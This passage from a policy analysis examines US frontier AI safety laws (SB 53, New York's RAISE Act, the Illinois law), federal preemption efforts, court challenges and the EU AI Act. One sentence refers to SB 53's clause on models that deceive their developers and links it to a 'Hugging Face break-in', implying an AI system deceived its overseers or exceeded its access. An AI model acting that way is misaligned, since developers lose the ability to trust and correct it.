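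The strength of the argument depends on how many models attackers are willing to try. Suppose one of four equally capable models has no filter, and an attacker tries two at random before giving up. The attacker has a 50% chance of finding the unfiltered model. If a second company removes its filter because the first has none, the chance of finding an unfiltered model rises to 83%. The second company's decision would make no difference to an attacker patient enough to try all four. But people who want to commit such attacks may well lack that patience, so a company that cites a rival's weakness is probably underestimating the risk it adds.

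The clauses do little to deter a company from being the first to drop a safeguard. A defender might compare them with tit for tat, in which each party cooperates as long as the others do, but that strategy works when retaliation hurts the party that cheated first. A developer that removes its biology filter loses almost nothing when a competitor does the same, because outsiders bear the extra risk.

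Making a framework binding does not help if the framework lets the company relax its safeguards when a rival lacks them. A company that does so has followed its framework, so SB 53 gives the attorney general nothing to enforce. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* argues that government should set the rule, and that competing laboratories should not have the discretion to abandon essential safeguards. The EU comes closer to this because Article 55 of its AI Act requires each developer to mitigate risks. The AI Office could refuse to let a developer omit a filter because a rival has none, though the Act does not settle the point.

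### Have the laws fixed today's methods in place?

The state laws borrowed heavily from the practices of the companies they regulate. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international proposals up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that resembled industry practice became law. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow".

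One worry is that binding frameworks will lock companies into one method. The idea of naming a dangerous ability and attaching safeguards to it comes from the companies' voluntary policies, and SB 53 now requires every large developer to describe its thresholds. But the act did not stop Anthropic from changing its policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that the company reorganised the policy less than two months after the act took effect, moved its notes on the old safety levels to an appendix, and had reached version 3.4 by July. A company that gave up thresholds entirely would still have to discuss them in its compliance framework, which would be inconvenient but would probably not keep it from adopting better ideas. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly defends mandated transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

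A second worry is that the laws favour the companies whose practices they copied. The advantage in compliance costs is small, because a newcomer does not need a framework until its revenue passes $500 million, and by then it can easily afford to write one. The larger benefit to established developers may be political, if a law that requires little more than these companies already do makes legislators think they have dealt with the problem.

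Two developments so far, however, suggest that a modest law can be a step towards a stronger one. Fourteen months after Newsom signed SB 53, his administration proposed state baseline standards for AI companies, and New York has given its new office the power to require further reporting. Neither yet sets a minimum standard for a biology filter, so the law still enforces the companies' own practice.

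### Can the rules for updating pull weak frameworks upward?

SB 53 requires companies to justify changes to their frameworks within 30 days. This addresses Stelling and colleagues' complaint that readers of Google's and xAI's frameworks could not tell whether a change reflected learning or a lower standard. But the rule applies equally to changes that strengthen a framework and changes that weaken it. A company could justify dropping a precaution by writing that its competitors do not take it. That might embarrass a company with a reputation for safety, but would matter much less to one that had never claimed such a reputation.

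The company must also review its framework every year, but it does the review itself. Google's 2026 version commits the company to assess whether the framework is still appropriate and whether the company has followed it, and to do so earlier if it has reason to doubt either. This closely resembles the assessment in the EU's Code. Such a review could catch a threshold that a new kind of model has made obsolete, if the reviewers want to find one.

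California's yearly review covers only the act's definitions of models and developers. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, the European figure, could extend the act to companies that have no framework. It would not improve xAI's framework, because a weak framework can satisfy the act under either threshold.

The Code's "state-of-the-art" standard is the only one of these rules that rises as the industry improves. The gap between the median framework, at 18%, and the combined best provisions, at 54%, gives a rough idea of how far weaker companies could improve by copying others. Under Article 56 of the AI Act, the AI Office is also to encourage revision of the Code as standards emerge.

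This standard is only as strong as the leading companies' frameworks. If those companies stop improving them, or all adopt clauses that let them relax their commitments together, the state of the art stops rising and may fall. Even the best provisions combined earned only 40% on safeguards for deployed models, so a company that copied them all would still fall well short. The AI Office could require more than common practice under Article 55's duty to mitigate risk. By early December 2026 it had opened no formal case, so no company had yet had to defend an outdated framework in public.

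## Can the state laws survive federal opposition?

A safety framework binds a company in California, New York or Illinois only while the state's law stands. In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered his administration to fight state AI laws. The developer xAI is asking federal judges to block a California disclosure law similar to SB 53. Congress is the most serious threat because it could override all three state laws with one statute, but by December 2026 the main bills before it would no longer have done so.

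### The order of December 2025

Trump's order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for a single "minimally burdensome" national policy and criticises the "patchwork" of state rules. It gave several agencies work to do:

- The Justice Department had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws.
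- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, including any that make developers disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.
- States on that list would lose some leftover money from a $42 billion broadband programme. Other agencies had to consider withholding grants from states unless they agreed not to enforce such laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

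The order does not mention SB 53, but its concern about compelled disclosure fits the act closely, because the act mostly requires disclosure.

An executive order cannot cancel a state law. Under the Constitution, federal law overrides state law, but Congress makes federal law, and a president can only direct how agencies use the powers Congress has given them. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts the order with the Airline Deregulation Act, in which Congress itself displaced state rules, and concludes that creating the task force does not change any company's obligations. The Justice Department would have to sue a state and persuade a judge that its law is invalid. Until that happens to SB 53, Larch, the hypothetical developer whose model helps with a pathogen, has to keep obeying it.

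The FCC has a similar problem. Congress gave it authority over communications by wire and radio, which probably does not cover an AI developer's safety documents. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court ruled that the commission could not impose a blanket ban on state rules for internet providers after giving up most of its own authority to regulate them.

The threat to funding also depends on Congress, which controls federal spending and decides what conditions agencies may attach to it. The order reflects this limit by withholding broadband money only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". A state that badly needs the money might still drop an AI law to avoid a long court case, but few seem to have done so yet. The Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported six months after the order that states were regulating AI more, and New York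 and Illinois both completed their frontier laws after Trump signed it.

### What the task force has done

On 9 January 2026, Attorney General Pam Bondi created a task force to challenge state AI regulations (Justice Department, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*, 2026). Its grounds for suing include that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*.

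Colorado's AI law, the only state AI law that Trump's order criticised by name, would have required companies to prevent their AI systems from discriminating against people. On 9 April, xAI sued to invalidate it, and the Justice Department joined the suit later that month. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) describes this as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026), the department argued that the law itself compelled discrimination by race and sex, in breach of the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) reported that Colorado had repealed the law by July.

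In August the department supported xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of people. It filed only a statement of interest, which gives a judge the government's view without making the government a party, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

The Justice Department does not appear to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois law. In Colorado and Minnesota it supported a company that had already gone to court, and no developer seems to have challenged any of the three frontier laws. The equal protection argument would not work against SB 53, because the act does not deal with discrimination. A free speech claim would be more plausible, but the right belongs to the developers, so the department would probably need one of them to sue. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and the other large developers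 were already doing much of what it requires.

The administration's view of AI safety has also changed. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the change to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's hacking abilities. Until then, officials had dealt with AI safety mainly by trying to override state laws. In early September Trump still dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax", but on 29 September he signed an accord on frontier model safety with the heads of the leading companies (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

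In October the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The Justice Department has also created a task force, which coordinates its criminal and civil AI cases and works with the White House force, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026).

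It would be awkward for the department to tell a judge that Illinois may not require yearly audits while the White House is telling the same companies to hire auditors. But the December 2025 order has no expiry date, so the administration could return to its earlier position without issuing a new order.

### Could a court find that the states have gone too far?

Federal law can override, or preempt, state law in three ways. Congress can say so in a statute. A court can find a conflict because a company cannot obey both laws, or because the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. Or Congress can regulate a subject so thoroughly that it leaves the states no room. Each of these depends on a federal law, and no federal statute sets safety duties for frontier AI developers, so a challenger would have little basis for a preemption claim.

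The Constitution limits how states can regulate trade even without a federal statute. It gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts infer that a state may not favour its own businesses over those of other states. A court can also strike down an even-handed state law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits.

The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in cramped pens. Almost all the pork that Californians eat comes from other states, so producers argued that California was in effect regulating farms across the country. All nine Supreme Court justices refused to adopt a general rule against state laws with large effects in other states, but the producers lost the case by only five votes to four.

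The case leaves state laws open to challenge, though. Five justices thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce. One of them, Amy Coney Barrett, still voted against the producers because she thought a judge could not weigh farmers' costs against Californians' moral objections. A judge could more easily weigh a developer's costs against a reduction in the risk of an attack, so the balancing test might matter more for AI laws than it did for the pork law.

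SB 53 should do well under that test because it treats developers from every state alike and its main burden is writing documents. The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is also weak as long as one document can satisfy all three laws, and lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine have suggested that one largely can.

California's November proposals for baseline safety standards and an emergency shutdown power would be easier to challenge in court than SB 53, partly because SB 53 requires so little. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so a state that dictated how the model must behave would be deciding for every other state too. If California required one biological threshold and Texas prohibited it, a developer could not sell the same model in both.

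### Compelled speech and xAI's suit over training data

Disclosure laws face a different constitutional problem because the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak. The Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer* generally lets a state require a business to disclose "purely factual" and uncontroversial information if the rule is reasonable. Judges demand a much stronger justification when a state compels other kinds of speech. The appeals court that struck down part of the conflict minerals rule relied on this distinction.

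The closest test for AI is *xAI v. Bonta*. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish high-level summaries of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company claims California is taking its property without compensation, forcing it to speak, and enforcing a law too vague to follow.

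On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind federal judges in California. xAI filed its main argument in May, and California replied in July. CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, wrote in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that it expected a ruling later in the year. A win for xAI at this stage would suspend the law and send the case back to Bernal, but the appeals court's reasoning could affect SB 53 immediately.

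CAIDP argues that removing certain material from the training data is probably the best safeguard against CBRN misuse, and that outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has done so unless the developer discloses its data. But the high-level summary that AB 2013 requires is unlikely to reveal whether a company left out particular virology papers, so the law would help less than CAIDP implies.

Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that xAI's property claim against AB 2013 would be weaker against SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets. AB 2013 also covers models released as far back as January 2022, before the law existed, which helps xAI argue that it had expected to keep its data secret.

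The free speech claim is more dangerous for the state laws. xAI wants courts to apply *Zauderer* only to disclosures that prevent deception in advertising or to speech that proposes a sale. Sokhansanj notes that this would call into question SB 53, the RAISE Act, and many financial, environmental and health disclosures. He thinks the claims in this suit face significant hurdles, and notes that the Supreme Court recently declined to reconsider the doctrine in a case about graphic cigarette warnings.

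California's defence of AB 2013 would be hard to apply to SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta told the appeals court that AB 2013 gives consumers facts that help them choose between products and called this "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). A safety framework describes how a company protects people who mostly aren't its customers. Legislators stepped in because buyers do not demand that protection, which also makes the framework hard to defend as information for buyers.

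Two Ninth Circuit rulings from 2024 would also help a challenger. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making online businesses assess the risk that their services would expose children to harmful material. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it reached the same conclusion about a law that made social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. California could respond that those laws pushed companies to take positions on lawful speech, whereas SB 53 concerns weapons and cyberattacks. This is a good argument, but a court might not accept it.

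### The SB 53 duties most at risk

The duty to publish a framework looks the most exposed. It makes a company explain which abilities could make a model catastrophically dangerous, and experts disagree about that. Most of the other duties ask for plainer facts or regulate conduct:

| Duty under SB 53 | A challenger's best argument | How exposed it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | It compels opinions about a disputed danger | Most |
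| Publish summaries of risk assessments | It compels the company's judgment of risk as well as test results | High |
| Avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk | It may reach interviews and political debate, where the First Amendment protects some false statements | Moderate |
| Send the state summaries of internal-use risk | It compels opinions, though only officials see them | Moderate |
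| Report critical safety incidents | It compels speech, but about events that have happened | Low |
| Publish release dates, languages and intended uses | Very little, since these are plain facts | Low |
| Refrain from punishing whistleblowers | Very little, since this regulates conduct | Low |

If a court struck down only the duty to publish the framework, Larch might still have to write and follow one, but outsiders could not check whether it complied. The Midas Project needed the published text to accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework over GPT-5.3-Codex.

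A law that requires developers to report numbers should be easier to defend in court than one that requires explanations, because it compels them to state facts. For example, a rule could make every developer report what share of attacks got past its biology filter under a fixed test. New York's DIGIT may have the power to write such a rule. The results would be more useful to a regulator than a company's account of its "approach", though the state would have to let companies keep details from attackers.

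### How Congress moved away from overriding the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. Senate rules exclude provisions that have little to do with the budget from such bills, so the Senate Commerce Committee changed the ban to require states to stop regulating AI if they wanted broadband money, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. On 1 July the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. That month, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) identified SB 53, the RAISE Act and a Michigan bill as the most significant state proposals on frontier risk. The first two are now law.

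The next serious attempt to override state laws offered federal safety rules in return. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but not laws on how people use or deploy one. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that, according to a document from Trahan's office, the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". State attorneys general could have enforced the new federal standards.

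The draft was stronger than SB 53 in several ways. It would have required an audit twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Its penalty of up to $1 million a day would also have settled how to count a violation that continues over time. Alder, the hypothetical developer with revenue of $50 billion, could have owed up to $365 million for breaking a promise to run classifiers for a year. A penalty that large would justify running classifiers costing $100 million a year if the chance of paying it in full were above 27%.

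The federal draft also defined a critical safety incident without requiring that anyone be harmed, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That would remove the condition that keeps most near misses out of SB 53's reports. But the draft left out the clause on models that deceive their developers, the only SB 53 clause that might have covered the Hugging Face break-in. Like the state laws, it let each developer set its own thresholds for catastrophic risk.

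Critics objected to what states would give up. Brad Carson, the president of ARI, said the draft would turn the current floor on state AI legislation into "a federal ceiling". Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good as written. These concerns may have been partly overstated. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* notes that the draft exempted state laws of general applicability, which would probably have included the consumer protection and nuisance laws that Bonta used against OpenAI.

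Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, seven weeks after the draft, which *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* called fast for Congress. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* says the new bill would have overridden only new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. The bill also set its upper tiers by spending on AI development over the previous 36 months instead of by revenue, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). That would catch a laboratory that spends heavily before it has many customers, which SB 53's revenue test can miss.

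House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That month, Republican senators blocked attempts to speed two AI safety bills through the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues.

### The bills pending in December 2026

Three proposals were under discussion by 4 December, and Hashim and colleagues report that none would override stronger state laws. They call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

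| Proposal | Effect on state laws | Who tests models | What a developer would have to meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| June draft, Obernolte and Trahan | Overrides laws on model development for three years | Auditors, twice a year | Its own published framework |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Overrides new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures | Independent evaluators | No binding federal safety standard |
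| FRONTIER Act, revised by Trahan | Leaves stronger state laws alone | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standard |
| MONITOR Act, Senator Adam Schiff | Leaves stronger state laws alone | Independent verification organisations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Leaves stronger state laws alone | Government evaluators inside companies | Safety standards that the government sets |

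The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act would go beyond disclosure. Under SAFE, government evaluators would test Larch's model before Larch used it internally or sold it, and the commerce secretary could stop the release. Larch could not avoid the standard by setting its own biological threshold too high. MONITOR would require Larch to obtain a licence for the model, so an official would have to approve its safeguards before any customer could use the model. The revised FRONTIER Act relies much more on outside checks, but it would let the government block a dangerous model, which SB 53 does not.

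SAFE has a serious weakness in dealing with misuse, though. Its liability rule covers unintended actions that a model takes against other people. A chatbot that advises a customer on growing a pathogen has arguably taken no action against anyone, so the victims of an attack might not be able to use the rule. Most of SAFE's measures would also take effect only 18 months after it passed.

Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs wrote the SAFE draft with Republican Celeste Maloy. It is the only one of the three with support from both parties, since Obernolte has not joined the revised FRONTIER Act. Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November and take over in January 2027. A broad ban on state AI laws is now much less likely, because they can refuse to bring one to a vote.

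Congress may still not pass binding standards. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, which would require Republican support, and Trump can veto a bill unless two-thirds of both houses override him. Bills that have not passed by early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The remaining risk to the states falls in the few weeks before then. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported in October that some Democrats feared Republicans would use those weeks to push through a bill of their choosing. One candidate was a bill that Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating, though it seemed far from agreement.

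### One national rule or several state ones?

The case for a national rule is stronger for mass-casualty misuse than for most subjects. A pathogen released in Ohio would spread to other states. If California makes its developers pay for better safeguards, people in all fifty states benefit, while California bears much of the cost to its industry. A state therefore has too little reason to regulate, much as a developer has too little reason to buy a filter. The federal government also has weapons scientists and classified intelligence that a state emergency office cannot match, so it can better judge whether Larch's model helps someone make a weapon.

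The order's argument against 50 different regimes is less persuasive for these laws. Only three states have such a law, and start-ups, which according to the order suffer most from a patchwork, have few duties under any of them.

States can reply that Congress has had time to act but has passed nothing. All the binding American rules on frontier safety frameworks came from states, and the federal proposals borrowed from them. The June draft used SB 53's figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage, and several of the December proposals rely on independent verifiers like those California has begun to license. States can also keep enforcing their own laws when a federal agency relaxes its rules, as the SEC's staff did with the conflict minerals audits. If an AI law gave one federal regulator sole authority, a later administration could stop enforcing it, and nobody else could take over.

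Congress could keep most of the advantages of both a national standard and state laws by setting a national minimum and letting states go further. Developers would still face some differences between states, which would be a burden if one state demanded something unusual. That burden seems small compared with the danger of fixing a weak standard for the whole country while the technology is changing quickly. The three December proposals take this approach. A federal standard that barred stricter state laws would be easier to defend if it were as strict as SAFE's and state attorneys general could enforce it.

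### What doubt does to spending on safeguards

Companies sometimes delay an investment that would be profitable now because they expect to know more later. Suppose California adopted a binding security standard, and meeting it would cost Alder $300 million upfront for new facilities to protect its model weights. If the law survives, the facilities would save Alder $100 million a year in expected penalties for five years. Alder thinks the law has a 70% chance of surviving and expects a final ruling in a year.

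If Alder builds now, its expected gain is 70% of $500 million, minus the $300 million cost, or $50 million. If it waits, there is a 30% chance that the law falls and Alder spends nothing, and a 70% chance that the law survives and Alder builds a year late, gaining $400 million minus $300 million. The expected gain from waiting is $70 million, so Alder waits even though building now would be profitable. In the meantime, its weights are easier to steal.

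Doubt about whether a law will survive gives a company the most reason to delay spending it cannot recover, such as spending on secure buildings. It gives less reason to delay classifiers, because most of their cost comes from running them and the company could switch them off if the law fell. Such doubt is therefore more likely to delay protection against theft than to remove a filter. A state can reduce the gain from waiting by making first-year penalties large and certain, if its courts allow it to collect them after a challenge fails.

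Doubt about whether the existing state laws will survive matters little to developers' spending, because the laws are so weak. If there were an even chance that a court would strike down SB 53, Alder's expected fine would halve, but that fine is already too small to affect its decision about a classifier. The doubt probably matters more to prospective auditors. An audit company has to hire biologists and security testers before the Illinois audits begin in 2028, and it may hesitate if Congress might eliminate its market first. The June draft would have overridden the Illinois law but required audits twice as often, so auditors might have gained from it.

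Uncertainty can also push companies to spend sooner. After the summer's incidents, a developer's next model may need a licence under a law like MONITOR, or have to pass government tests under one like SAFE. A company that already has a strong biology filter would be ready, while a rival without one might have to delay a launch. How a company responds depends on whether it expects the next rule to be weaker or stricter, and proposals have become stricter over the past six months.

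These are deductions from a simple model, and there is little evidence about how actual companies behave. Anthropic installed its biology classifiers before the Senate rejected the ten-year ban on state AI laws, which suggests that legal uncertainty does not stop a company that already wants the safeguard. We can infer little from this about a company that would act only if forced to.

### If the state laws fell, would Europe hold practice in place?

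A federal court or Congress could overturn SB 53 but not the EU's AI Act, so developers that sell their most capable models in Europe would still have to assess and mitigate systemic risks. CSIS sees signs that regulators are beginning to agree on safety frameworks. Companies that signed the Code of Practice have also promised to maintain such a framework whatever happens in the United States.

European rules would protect Americans best where a company cannot easily have one practice for Europe and another for the rest of the world. Alder would test a model's biological abilities once, and the same security would protect the same weights everywhere. Classifiers are different because they sit outside the model. Alder could keep them for European users and remove them for American ones, which would save most of the computing cost and win back American drug companies as customers.

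The AI Office would have a good argument against that. Article 55 covers systemic risks "at Union level", and an epidemic that began with an American customer could reach Europe within days. If the office took this view, it would require Alder to have an adequate filter on its American service. No company has had to answer this argument yet, and the American government would probably object to Brussels deciding how an American company serves Americans. A developer that found the demand too expensive could also delay its best models in Europe or leave the market.

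Some protections would disappear even if Europe enforced its rules firmly. American employees who report a dangerous filter would lose SB 53's protection. California officials would no longer receive incident reports, and the AI Office has no general duty to share the reports it receives with them. Groups like the Midas Project would also find it harder to notice a broken promise, because the Code doesn't require companies to publish as much as SB 53 does.
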